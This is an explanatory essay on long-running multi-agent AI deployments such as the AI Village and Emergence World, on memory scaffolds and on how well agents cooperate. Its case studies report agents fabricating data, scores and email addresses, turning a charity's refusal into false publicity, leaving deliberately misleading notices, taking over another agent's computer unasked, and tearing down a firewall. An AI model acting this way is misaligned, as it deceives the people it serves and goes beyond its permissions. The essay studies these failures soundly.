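# What long-running AI agent deployments show about cooperation between agents

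## The deployments and the question put to them

Since 2025 several organisations have left AI agents running for weeks or months, with memories that last from one day to the next, working tools and some contact with people. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs the AI Village, where models from competing companies share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity. In Project Vend, Anthropic let one of its Claude models manage a small shop in its San Francisco office. Emergence AI built Emergence World, a simulated town whose inhabitants vote, trade, steal and can die. These are usually discussed alongside an older experiment, Project Sid, in which the company Altera filled Minecraft worlds with agents. All four bear on whether AI agents can work together over long periods, but to very different degrees, since Project Vend had a single agent and Project Sid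 lasted an afternoon.

In this literature, an agent is a language model that works in a loop. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the Village's version. The software sends the model a prompt containing its situation, the tools it may use, its own notes and the latest events. The model replies in a fixed format with one action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or posting a chat message. A server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends it back in a new prompt, and the cycle repeats. The model doesn't change between passes, so anything an agent carries forward is text that a program includes in a later prompt. That program, with its prompts, tools, memory and schedule, is called the scaffold. When an agent forgets a promise to another agent, the fault may lie in the model or the scaffold, and the transcript alone may not show which.

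A persistent deployment is a run in which the same agents continue for days or longer, so their memory and the results of earlier actions carry forward. The Village fit this definition only loosely at first, because three of its four original agents left within the first month. According to Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?*, it opened with GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AI Digest's timeline shows that GPT-4o left on 15 April 2025, o1 on 16 April and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April. By June 2026, departures were rare, according to Binksmith.

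### Coordination and cooperation

In a coordination problem, the parties want the same outcome and have to fit their actions together. For example, when a phone call between two friends drops and both want to go on talking, neither gets through if both dial at once. A situation is mixed-motive when the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as when four flatmates all prefer a clean kitchen but each prefers that somebody else scrub the pans. Cooperation, in the strict sense, means acting for the joint benefit when one could gain by not doing so.

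The remedies also differ. The friends need a convention (whoever called first calls back), and once they have it, neither has a reason to break it. The flatmates can draw up a rota in five minutes, but they will still be tempted to shirk.

Most activity in the Village is of the first kind. Binksmith describes its goals as usually collaborative, though sometimes each agent builds something of its own, and occasionally they compete, as in a chess tournament. Agents that have all been told to organise an event may duplicate one another's work or lose a shared document, but none of them stands to gain from these mistakes. A smooth week is therefore evidence that they can coordinate, but only weak evidence that they would keep an agreement that required them to give something up. The contests add little evidence on this point, because two chess players have almost nothing to gain by cooperating.

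Each thirty-agent village in *Project Sid* (2024) also had a single shared goal, to survive and build an efficient village. Interests did conflict in Anthropic's shop, where customers pressed for discounts the shop could not afford, but those customers were people. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting much closer to the flatmates' kitchen. Its agents need energy and credits to stay alive, can give credits away or steal them, and vote on rules that bind everyone.

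It is also unclear what counts as a gain for an agent. A game's designer can score every move, but most actions in the Village have no comparable score. An agent's "interest" there is the goal in its prompt plus whatever its training inclines it to do. An agent that shares its work freely may be resisting a temptation to withhold it, or may have no such temptation.

### A short game as contrast

Researchers have tested cooperation more directly in sandboxes, closed environments that they reset after each short episode. In GovSim, a well-known sandbox that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, a group of language-model agents draws on a common resource, such as the fish in a lake, and the resource regrows from whatever they leave.

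To illustrate the conflict with made-up figures, suppose five agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock doubles between rounds up to a ceiling of 100. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the group can continue indefinitely. If each takes 20, no fish are left. If one agent takes 20 and the others take 10, 40 tonnes remain and grow to 80. To hold the stock at 80, the five can then take only 40 tonnes per round, or 8 each. The greedy agent has gained 10 tonnes once but loses 2 in every later round. It breaks even after five more rounds and is worse off from then on, while the other four are worse off from the next round onward.

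The incentive to overfish therefore depends on the length of the game. An agent gains from overfishing when three rounds are left but not when thirty are left, even if nobody retaliates. This is one reason to want long runs.

The models in the 2024 study are several generations old, so its scores are out of date. But an experimenter can still run its game many times, change a single rule and compare the results, which is a great advantage over every long deployment. The drawback is that each new game begins with a full lake and agents with no past.

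Because of that reset, an agent's memory has no time to build up and develop errors. A Village agent keeps its notes through every change of goal, and Binksmith reports that agents sometimes stop recording that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. The reset also erases reputations, whereas Emergence World stores a record of each agent's trust, alliances and conflicts with every other agent, so a theft on the second day can still affect their relations on the tenth. Goals in a game stay the same, while the Village usually gets a new one on Monday, and the previous week's division of labour may no longer suit it.

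A game also leaves out any later repair work, because it ends when the score is settled. In the summer of 2025, the Village ran a contest to see whose merchandise shop could make the most profit, and Claude Opus 4 won with $126. After the contest, according to the AI Digest timeline, whose summaries were written by a Claude model and may contain errors, the agents found that their T-shirts were on sale in single sizes only and struggled with the fault for two days.

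Closed games also receive no outside input, whereas strangers email the Village agents, and Emergence World takes in real weather and news. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky gives a similar reason for running the Village, which is that controlled tests of narrow skills do not show what an agent will do with a computer, an internet connection and an open-ended goal.

### The four deployments side by side

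| | AI Village | Project Vend, first phase | Project Sid | Emergence World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Since 1 April 2025 | Spring 2025 | 2024 | Study of May 2026 |
| Agents | 4 at the start; over 15 in June 2026; 27 in the latest count | 1 | Mostly 25 to 50; 500 in one run | 10 in each of five worlds |
| Models | Leading models from several companies, with new ones joining on release | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini; one world mixes all four |
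| Wall-clock length | Over a year, on weekdays; 2 hours a day at first, later 8 | Weeks | 20 minutes to just over 4 hours | 15 days |
| Memory | Notes that the agent writes and from time to time shortens | Notes that the agent writes and looks up | Short-term and long-term stores | Event record, diary, relationship labels |
| Human contact | Open chat with viewers until August 2025; since then email, a few staff messages a week, and outreach with staff approval | Office staff as customers; Andon Labs workers for restocking | None in the experiments | News, weather and web pages |
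| At stake | Donations, sales and events in the real world | The shop's money | Items, food and taxes inside the game | Energy and credits; agents can die |

Figures for the Village need dates because the project keeps growing. It ran for two hours a day until 18 July 2025, then for three, and from 22 October for four. In June 2026 Binksmith's FAQ listed over 15 agents and four hours a day. A later edition, on the AI Village newsletter by late July, gives eight hours a day, from nine to five Pacific time, although the older figures still appear further down. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, also gives eight hours and counts 27 agents, the highest number so far and one found only in her article. The figures therefore conflict less than they seem to. But a finding from the spring of 2025 concerns four weak agents with a crowd of human helpers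 in the chat, and it can't be taken as a description of the present group.

The Project Sid report describes short experiments, which do not support the project's reputation as a long-lived civilisation. The experiments on roles and on taxation lasted 20 minutes each. A run in which 49 agents gathered items lasted four hours, and the study of friendships among 50 agents lasted slightly longer, equal to 12 days inside the game. The work on memes and religion rests on a single run with 500 agents that lasted at least two hours. Altera also tried more than 1,000 agents, but these overloaded the Minecraft server and some stopped responding, so the report analyses the smaller run. Project Sid can show how fast groups of agents fall into certain patterns, but not whether those patterns would last a week.

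Project Vend was less exposed to the outside world than a real shop would be. Its agent, which the staff called Claudius, had an email tool that could not send real emails, and Andon Labs, the safety company that helped run the trial, played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. But the money and the customers were real. This first phase had only one agent, so it is useful to the comparison mainly for what it shows about memory and pressure from humans.

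Emergence World falls between a deployment and a sandbox. Akkil and colleagues insist that it is not a sandbox, because it receives live information. But they started every world from the same state and ran each configuration several times, which the operators of the Village cannot do because it has one continuous history. They report one representative run per world.

Larger projects have since appeared. Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) covers a persistent agent world that the company opened to the public that summer. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which 936 research agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server. Neither can yet support much of the argument, because the first is an operator's account of its own first week and the second is a commentator's summary.

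### Measures of length

"A month" can mean very different amounts of activity. A month in the Village comes to about 80 hours if the agents run four hours each weekday, or about 160 if they run eight. The gap between calendar time and running time was wider in the early days. The agents had 33 days to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person, but AI Digest counts only 48 hours of running time in that period, or six ordinary working days. If the Village kept to its published hours every weekday, it ran for roughly 820 hours in its first year, the equivalent of about 34 days without a break.

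Emergence World ran continuously for 15 days, or 360 hours, which is as much running time as the Village had in four and a half months at four hours a day. Akkil and colleagues call the period real time in one place and simulated time in another. The two probably coincide, since the town keeps New York time and follows that city's actual weather. In Project Sid, they differed greatly. Twelve game days passed in four hours, making each game day 20 minutes long, so the experiments on roles lasted about one game day.

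Even the number of hours does not show how much an agent did. In the mixed town of Emergence World, the two agents with Claude models took 8,168 actions in total and the three with Grok models took 2,277, more than a fivefold difference per agent. Early deaths may explain some of this difference, because only three of the ten inhabitants lasted the full period.

Which measure matters depends on the process under study. Memory loss depends on the number of actions, since the Village scaffold prompts an agent to condense its recent past into notes after every 40 actions. Trust between two agents depends on how often they have dealt with each other, which none of these measures records directly. Anything that involves people depends on calendar time. If a charity takes three days to answer an email, a four-hour run will end before the reply arrives, however quickly the agents work and whatever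 date the game shows.

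## How agents are kept running for weeks

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a few hours of clicking and chatting in the AI Village would fill it. An agent that runs for weeks therefore has to discard most of its past and decide many times a day what to keep. Its memory of the other agents, including what they agreed and who let whom down, depends on how well it chooses.

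### The Village loop

Binksmith explains that each prompt begins with text from the staff, including a reminder of the current goal. The agent's notes come next, followed by the latest events and the thoughts behind the agent's recent actions. Each action and the screenshot that follows it make the next prompt longer.

After 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to use a "consolidate" tool, which prompts it to write down everything it wants to remember from its current context. The scaffold adds this note to the end of the agent's memory and starts a new session. The new session leaves out most of the recent events, although Kozobarich writes that it still opens with recent chat and a limited stretch of computer history.

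The notes pile up too, and once they exceed a certain length, the scaffold prompts the agent to rewrite them more briefly. The instructions are to keep as much as possible and to avoid an absurdly short version. A rewrite is still riskier than an ordinary consolidation, which adds a note and leaves the older ones unchanged, because the agent can drop or distort anything already in the notes.

Consolidations are frequent. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile page with running totals for that agent, lists 358,414 computer actions and 43,181 messages over 2,038 hours, a combined rate of almost 200 an hour. If the agent consolidated once every 40 actions, counting messages as actions, it would write a new note about every 12 minutes, and about 10,000 notes in all.

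An agent that realises it has forgotten something can search the Village's history. It asks a question about a range of dates, and another model reads the full chat transcript for those dates and writes an answer. Because that model works from the transcript, it may not be able to answer questions about things the agent did on its computer and never mentioned in the chat.

In an engineering post on long-running applications, Anthropic describes two ways to handle a full context window. In compaction, a summary replaces the earlier part of the history and the same agent continues. In a reset, a new agent starts with an empty window and a structured handoff describing the current state and next steps. Some models start wrapping up their work too early as they approach what they take to be the context limit, and Anthropic reports that this can persist under compaction. The Village's method is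 closer to a reset and has the same weakness, since the new session can continue the work cleanly only if the handoff contains enough information.

To check whether the Village's software was to blame for the agents' problems, the staff ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Over four months they noticed no major difference in competence. The comparison covered only one pair of agents and relied on the staff's impressions, not a memory test, but it suggests that a better general-purpose scaffold would not have greatly changed the results.

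Memory also doesn't make an agent use its time. Kozobarich describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5, during a series of short sessions with technical faults, kept promising to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. The Village eventually needed an automatic nudge for idle agents, and it took several nudges to get Sonnet 4.5 back to work.

### Separate memories in Emergence World

In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues split what a Village agent keeps in one file into an event record, a diary and a set of relationship labels. The platform writes the event record, time-stamping everything the agent observes, does and discusses, so the agent can't carelessly leave something out. However, the agent has to query the record to see any of it. The diary holds the agent's periodic summaries of its own life, which are shorter and easier to use than the event record. The relationship labels cover every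 other inhabitant separately and come with a history of recent dealings.

Each agent labels its relationship with another agent as one of 20 types, such as collaborator, rival or best friend. The labels are one-way, so an agent may label as a collaborator another agent that labels it a rival. With a label, the agent doesn't have to reconstruct the relationship from hundreds of old events each time the two meet. If it doubts the label, it can still check those events, whereas a Village agent would find it much harder to check an old note.

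It is less clear whether this made the inhabitants more cooperative. Akkil and colleagues gave every agent all three memories and varied only the models, so their study cannot isolate the effect of the labels. That would require an ablation, a comparison run with one component removed. Memory also confounds any comparison of models over a long run, because two agents soon differ in their notes as well as their models.

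### How much memory cooperation needs

In the fishing example, a long enough game made greed unprofitable even without retaliation. Retaliation gives agents a second reason to hold back, but it works only if the agent that was harmed remembers it. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of this situation, can show roughly how much memory that takes. The figures here are illustrative and don't come from any deployment.

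In each of many rounds, two agents choose whether to cooperate or betray. If both cooperate, each receives R = 3. If both betray, each receives P = 1. An agent that betrays a cooperating partner receives T = 5, and the partner receives nothing. Suppose that each agent cooperates until it remembers a betrayal, then betrays forever.

The symbol δ (delta) is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent puts on the next round compared with the present one. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. The symbol m is the chance that the partner remembers a betrayal. For simplicity, the partner either remembers it for good or forgets it at once.

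An agent that betrays now gains T − R, which is 2. With probability m, it then receives P instead of R in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. The loss in the next round counts with weight δ, the one after that with weight δ², and so on, and these weights add up to δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if the gain is no greater than the expected loss:

T − R ≤ mδ(R − P)/(1 − δ)

With these payoffs, the condition reduces to δ ≥ 1/(1 + m). The threshold is 1/2 if the partner always remembers a betrayal (m = 1), 2/3 if it remembers half of them (m = 1/2), and about 0.91 if it remembers one in ten (m = 1/10). When δ is the chance of another round, those thresholds correspond to games that last 2, 3 and 11 rounds on average. The more the partner forgets, the longer the game must be expected to last before betrayal stops being worthwhile. If the partner never remembers (m = 0), betrayal is worthwhile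 however long the game is expected to last.

The formula leaves out the opposite error, in which an agent remembers a betrayal that never happened. Permanent punishment then ends cooperation even though nobody did anything wrong. If each round carried a 1% risk of such a false memory, the probability of cooperation lasting 100 rounds would be only 0.37. This could happen in the Village. According to AI Digest's profile of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a summary written by a Claude model, the agent alleged sabotage over innocent changes to shared code.

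The model fits Emergence World better than the Village, where agents need memory mainly to coordinate. They have to remember who took on which task and which copy of a document is current. An agent that forgets can wreck a plan even when it has no temptation to do so.

### Notes that lose their doubts

The forgotten Twitter accounts are the simplest kind of failure. A line drops out of the agent's notes, and nothing in the prompt then gives the agent a reason to search for it. Teammates can serve as a backup memory, since, according to Binksmith, another agent or one of the agent's own projects may happen to remind it.

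Kozobarich describes an error that is harder to notice, in which an agent writes that it has checked a document or resolved a problem but leaves out how sure it was. During that session, the agent can check the claim against its log of actions, and agents often catch mistakes this way. After several summaries, only the conclusion is left, and the agent treats it as settled in later sessions. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the Village agents, wrote of its own memory, "I will act as though the compression is lossless." An agent's remarks about itself are weak evidence of how it works, but this one is consistent with the loop's design.

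Repeated rewriting can quickly remove caveats while leaving the conclusions they qualify. Suppose a caveat has a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite, and its conclusion has a 99% chance. After ten rewrites, the caveat has about a 35% chance of remaining (0.9¹⁰) and the conclusion about 90%. Most of the remaining conclusions will then have lost their caveats, although no single rewrite removed much. These probabilities are invented, and real losses are unlikely to be so even, since an agent may always keep a warning it considers vital and drop a minor one at the first rewrite.

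An agent can also add new claims when it rewrites its memory. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes a case from that year's charity fundraiser, when the Village agents spent much of their time on social media sites for AI agents. Gemini 3.1 noticed that the agents there were talking to themselves in circles, and it sensibly noted which threads to avoid. When it later compressed its memory, it wrote that it had to avoid those threads to prevent "context collapse within the simulation", as if reading them might harm it.

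Unusually, the staff could trace this change, because they had the memory file from before the consolidation. The consolidation kept the instruction but changed the reason for it. That did little harm here, since the agent still avoided the same useless threads. But a reason determines how an agent applies a rule to new cases. An agent that avoids a thread because it is dull might return when the discussion improves, while one that fears for its sanity probably won't.

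### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its adversary

The longest-running case of this kind is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which joined the Village in April 2025. It was already reporting "catastrophic system failures" in its account of that summer's merchandise contest, AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. In the same year it published a plea for help from a "trapped AI". The staff repaired its computer and talked with it until its messages improved, so at least some of the problems it reported may have been real.

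Much of the rest was misclicking. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, field notes by Kozobarich and Horwitz, two observers who do not work for the project, describes how the agent gave its failures names such as "The Seven Layers of Validation Hell" and once led a week-long debugging effort that documented 26 bugs. The loop plausibly explains how misclicks grew into a belief that the software was faulty. The agent clicks in the wrong place, reports a fault and writes it into its memory. The next session starts with that note in the prompt, so the agent already has an explanation for another misclick, and the list gets longer. Testing this would require running the same agent with those notes removed.

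Binksmith eventually told the agents that most of their problems were user error. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this and recorded it as "The Great Misinterpretation" on what its notes call Day 252 (early December 2025). It wrote that the failures it had named were constructs born of its own mistakes. The correction did not last. In a later chess tournament it complained of "game-breaking bugs", and it quit when the staff suggested workarounds. During 2026 it wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", in which it claimed to have proof of an intelligent adversary working through the system.

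Gemini 3 Pro dealt with a correction differently. It asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the supposed bugs, and the volunteer could not. In its memory, Gemini 3 Pro then credited itself with disproving the bugs and left out Binksmith's part. The agent had reached the right conclusion but had no record of who had warned it, and so no reason to trust that person more the next time.

It is unclear how far the Geminis "believed" any of this. Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that the agents' displayed thoughts often described a problem as a simple misclick, while their messages and memories kept describing hostile bugs. They suspect that a separate model was summarising the thoughts before anyone saw them. But for an agent that starts a new session every few minutes, the version in memory matters most, because that is the one it rereads.

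When the manifesto appeared, the staff asked the other agents to help, and AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (July 2026) describes the nine-minute exchange that followed. Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6 suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro might be mistaken. Gemini 3.1 Pro took over Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer without asking. Gemini 2.5 Pro then began dismantling its firewall, the software that controls network traffic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 urged it to stop. Sonnet 4.6 told it bluntly that the adversary was imaginary. Opus 4.8 saw that the group was ganging up on it and proposed waiting. Gemini 2.5 Pro next wanted to prove its case with a long-abandoned firewall program, but the others talked it out of that too. Once it stopped tampering, it found that everything worked.

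The correction was in Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory at the end of the day and was still there a week later, after about 40 hours of running at eight hours a day and perhaps 200 memory consolidations. That makes it more durable than a polite reply in chat. But the December correction had also gone into memory, and a week is too short to show that this one will work better. Gemini 2.5 Pro went back to pursuing the Village's goals and blamed its misclicks on bugs instead of an enemy, but it did not become more competent.

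The episode is encouraging but weak evidence of cooperation. The staff had asked for help, and helping took most of the agents only a few minutes. GPT-5.1, the only agent with something to lose, was reluctant because it did not want to give up its progress in a game.

Teammates can also make matters worse, and at other times the Claude models had come to accept the Geminis' bug reports as fact. But an agent without teammates is not necessarily steady. Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) describes four stations, each run by a different model, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, all four started with the same prompt and $20. They chose the music, managed the money, dealt with listeners and had to find their own sponsors. The models developed quite different personalities,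 and the results ranged from competent to unhinged.

Each agent worked alone, so these differences can't have come from a colleague's false reports. They are weaker evidence of drift (change in the same agent over time), because four different models may well have sounded different on the first day. Andon Labs probably also switched models during the run. Claude Opus 4.7 did not exist six months before the company published its account in May 2026, so if The Decoder is right that the run lasted six months, that station must have started with another model.

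### Archives that nobody opens

The Village agents have tried to guard against forgetting by leaving handoff notes, lessons learned, personal essays and even poems in their Google and GitHub accounts. Kozobarich finds that they seldom reread them. They write guides for newcomers without telling the newcomers where to find them, and they relearn lessons already recorded in older documents. The search tool has not solved this. During the 2026 fundraiser, Tekofsky saw GPT-5.4 search the history repeatedly, but it did so as a kind of busy work, to monitor the Village.

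The design of the loop helps explain why agents neglect shared documents. An agent's own notes appear in every prompt automatically. To consult a shared document, the agent has to remember that it exists, suspect that it contains the answer, and use some of its 40 actions to find and read it.

*TerraLingua* (2026), the paper on the world that Cognizant later opened to the public, describes an environment in which shared writing is much harder to overlook. Its agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. They look for food, exchange or steal energy, reproduce, and die after at most 100 time steps. They can also leave texts, which the paper calls artifacts, in the cells. When an agent enters a cell with an artifact, the text is automatically added to its prompt. Each agent's private memory is a note of at most 250 tokens (word fragments), which it rewrites at every step. What an agent knows can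 outlast it only if it reaches other agents through messages or artifacts.

The researchers compared this standard version with one in which agents could write artifacts but never perceive them. They ran each version five times, and a Claude model tagged the behaviour in the logs. Without readable artifacts, altruistic acts such as giving away energy fell to 0.31 per agent, and aggression reached 0.12 per agent, the highest of any condition. Tool use, joint action and specialisation were also lower. Agents also wrote fewer artifacts, 3.29 each compared with 5.31 in the standard version.

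This is stronger evidence than the Village's, because the researchers changed one thing and repeated the runs. It supports Kozobarich's point that records help a group only if its members read and build on them. Shared writing went with more generous behaviour, but the populations with unreadable artifacts lasted longest, 2,251 steps on average against 1,671. The paper suggests this was because their agents had less to process.

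Agents are not always honest in what they write for each other. One agent left a notice that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to mislead the others and keep the path clear for itself. Such a notice has more influence when more agents read the archive it is in.

Agents can also spend too much effort on writing. When the prompt encouraged creativity, they produced 9.62 artifacts each but neglected food and reproduction. Their populations died out after 108 steps on average, barely more than one lifetime.

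A longer private memory did not help either. In another version, agents saw their observations and actions from the previous 20 steps instead of only the latest one. Their populations lasted 755 steps on average, less than half as long as in the standard version, and agents wrote an average of only 2.84 artifacts each. The paper attributes this to the burden of processing more text. All the agents used a fairly small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so a stronger one might cope better. Village agents also choose what to write down, whereas these agents got a raw log, which may have made it harder to pick out the few facts they needed to find food.

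## Working toward a shared goal in the AI Village

The AI Village staff start a shared goal by posting a message in the group chat. After that, Binksmith explains, they send perhaps one to four steering messages in a typical week. The agents themselves propose a plan, divide the work, report to one another and judge whether the result is good enough. The goal ends when the staff announce the next one. Because there is no customer or anyone else who has to accept the result, a group can end its week with a long final report without having made anything that works.

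### A story in the park

In May 2025, after the agents finished a charity fundraiser, the staff let them choose their next goal. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, the agents wanted to write an interactive story together. The staff hinted that this was a modest aim for a team of leading models, so the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter and set out to celebrate the story with 100 people in person.

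The agents divided the work within hours. GPT-4.1 wrote the whole story, *Resonance*, in the chat. Claude Sonnet 3.7 turned it into slides, Gemini 2.5 Pro made illustrations, and o3 began looking for a venue, using a budget it had invented. The illustrations were good, but Gemini failed to share most of them, and the other agents ignored the one it sent by email. The staff found the rest on Gemini's computer after the event.

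The venue search went worse. Over 26 days, three agents sent a total of eight emails to venues, and one venue that replied quoted $7,500. With about a week left, the staff told the agents to stop looking and pick a public park, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025). o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco. The agents also spent four days searching for a list of 93 contacts that o3 had made up.

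Sonnet 3.7 built the sign-up form and promoted the event on Twitter. Two days before the event, the agents still had no host and no confirmed guests. Claude Opus 4 then opened the form's responses and found eight sign-ups. It emailed two of those people to ask whether they would host, and both said yes. But Sonnet had made the same request on Twitter, where Larissa Schiavo had already volunteered, so the agents now had three volunteers to host the event when they needed only one.

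AI Village counted 23 people at the event on 18 June. Schiavo read out the slides and the audience voted on what the characters should do. When one slide was missing some text, Opus 4 rewrote it while they waited. The agents had produced a story, slides, a website and a working form, and had recruited a host and an audience. They had not finished an audience poll, which Sonnet never shared, or an invitation page, which o3 abandoned at the phone verification step. The agents did most of the finished work themselves, but the staff made the decision that saved the event.

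### A study with no groups to compare

In September 2025, the staff gave six agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. AI Village's *Research Robots* describes how GPT-5 collected ideas from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, then proposed a complete plan to study how much people trust recommendations from an AI. The other agents accepted the plan.

Opus 4.1 made the plan much bigger. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, the design combined three factors with three, three and two levels, making 18 conditions. With five scenarios for each condition, the agents needed 90 different texts. Opus 4.1 calculated that they also needed 126 participants, or seven per condition. Sonnet 3.7 added laboratory rooms, experimenters and time slots that did not exist. After four days, the staff told the agents to concentrate on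 what they could do with a computer and an internet connection, and asked them to drop promises of payment, confidentiality and ethical review that they could not keep.

Two agents then did nearly all the work. Opus 4.1 built the survey, ran a pilot and analysed the data. Sonnet 3.7 recruited most of the participants, first by email and then through a Twitter post. It had invented most of the email addresses. Gemini tested the survey and wrote a final report that criticised the whole experiment. Grok 4 was supposed to prepare the texts but could not operate its tools, and by the eighth day it had started playing a game. o3 spent almost the entire period logging supposed software bugs. GPT-5 helped o3 and also wrote a more sensible survey than Opus 4.1's, but never showed it to anyone.

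The survey drew 39 responses. When Opus 4.1 exported them on the last day, it found that the survey had never assigned anyone to a condition. The agents had meant to assign participants by the last digit of their birth year. The survey asked for the digit, but no one had built the step that would use it. Tekofsky describes the fault as a missing control condition, but the survey had no separate groups at all. Even with correct assignment, each of the 18 conditions would have had only about two people.

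The same agent had written both the design and the survey, so the mismatch did not come from miscommunication between agents. Gemini and Sonnet had both tested the survey in the pilot, and they missed it too. A tester who checks only that a form opens and accepts answers will not discover that it belongs to a different experiment from the one in the design.

### A benefits screener without users

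The following month, the agents spent two weeks trying to reduce global poverty as much as possible (AI Digest, *Reduce global poverty as much as you can*, 2025). o3 opened a strategy document, while GPT-5 set up a separate "hub" with a spreadsheet of benefit programmes, such as Medicaid in the United States and Bolsa Família in Brazil. The agents decided to turn the spreadsheet into a screener, a web page where people enter their circumstances and see which programmes they may qualify for.

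o3 wrote the core of the application and Sonnet 3.7 designed its appearance. Claude Haiku 4.5, which joined on the third day, wrote the eligibility rules for all 12 programmes. It also noticed that the link everyone had been using for the spreadsheet was broken. The agents then discovered that none of them could open files on another's computer, so they had to paste their code to one another through the chat.

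By the first Friday, o3 had put a version online, but its page for Brazil did not work, and the agents spent the day repeatedly checking the same fault. The staff suggested that they divide the work instead. In the second week, o3 took on the Brazilian document and GPT-5 handled the publishing, while Opus 4.1 built another screener by itself. That screener worked and covered six countries and more than 15 programmes, but visitors needed a password.

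To find users, the agents prepared a campaign on Reddit, which blocked them. Gemini proposed emailing charities instead. The others divided up the list, and within a day they had written to more than 50 organisations. The only substantive answer was a polite refusal from Heifer International, which the agents later turned into false publicity. Some of the emails probably reached nobody, since Tekofsky found that Claude models attempted about 300 emails during this goal and the next, and only dozens got through.

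On the last day, o3 needed to add two spaces to a configuration file so that the joint website would update. Several agents worked on this in parallel, but time ran out after seven failed attempts to upload the correction. By the end of the two weeks, no member of the public had used either screener.

The agents were quickest when their tasks were independent. A badly written email to one charity does not spoil an email to another, so six agents can write roughly six times as many as one. A website's parts have to fit together, and the agents spent most of their time on the parts that did not. More agents could not speed up the final correction, because only one file needed changing and none of them had working access to it.

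### How newer models did

These results are from 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. From April to December 2025, the Village pursued 16 goals with 19 models. Tekofsky reports that early agents often invented facts or lost their way within minutes or hours, whereas those of late 2025 were more truthful and stayed on task longer. Unlike o3, GPT-5.2 did not habitually abandon the goal to work on spreadsheets. Claude Opus 4.5 worked nearly twice as fast as Sonnet 3.7, playing 15 chess matches to its 8 in a tournament and making 18 exhibits to its 8 for an online museum. However, these figures compare individual agents and do not show whether the group had become better at combining its members' work. The group's effectiveness still tended to drop once the obvious tasks were done.

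In 2026, the staff set goals similar to each of the three earlier ones, which allows a rough comparison. By then they usually split the chat into two rooms, "#best" for the strongest model from each leading developer and "#rest" for the others.

The agents received the research goal in May. AI Digest's *Perform novel research!* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 tested whether AI judges favour their own answers. Each agent answered 30 prompts and then scored all the answers under four conditions. Gemini supplied 160 invented scores, but GPT-5.5 noticed. The study found that Claude and Gemini modestly preferred answers labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 showed no such preference. Kimi scored its own answers lower than the others' because about 11 of its 30 were off topic. Unlike the 2025 study, this one compared conditions, although it also needed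 no human participants.

In June, four agents had a week to organise an event in San Francisco. According to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), GPT-5.5 proposed a "field day" for humans and AIs, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a showcase, and the group merged the two almost at once. By the middle of the first afternoon they had a paid venue, a date and a sign-up page. Claude Fable 5, which joined on the second day, went through the materials as a shy guest would and found a station where visitors would have got stuck, which the others fixed that day.

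The agents worked this quickly in large part because the staff had provided $1,000 and a week of Schiavo's time. She offered the agents two venues and signed the rental agreement, so they hardly had to search for a venue, which had taken up most of the 2025 goal. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, fewer than at the park event. Some old coordination problems remained. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both prepared the same page of instructions for helpers, and agents duplicated work in similar ways several times that day. During the show, Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to answer its first cue because it was consolidating its memory, and Kimi K2.6 missed its turn twice.

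The week after, the agents in the same room worked on reducing global suffering. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026), GPT-5.5 proposed a free first-aid website, and Opus 4.8 had it online within eleven minutes. By Friday it covered 14 topics and worked without an internet connection. Kimi wanted to add Spanish, French and Hindi versions, but Opus 4.8 noticed that the "translations" were just the English text with a language label in front. The agents had clearly improved at building and checking since the screener, but not at reaching people, as they put the site's measured reach at about zero. The Village's fundraisers brought in about $2,000 in 2025 and $510 in 2026, according to Tekofsky, which also shows that a more capable group does not automatically get more from the public.

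The Village then stopped setting shared goals for several months. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) covers 6 July to 6 November, a period that began with 22 agents, each with a separate goal. Some agents still worked together, and Opus 4.8's goal was to help all the others achieve theirs. But the most recent evidence on a whole room pursuing one shared goal comes from June.

### Process inflation

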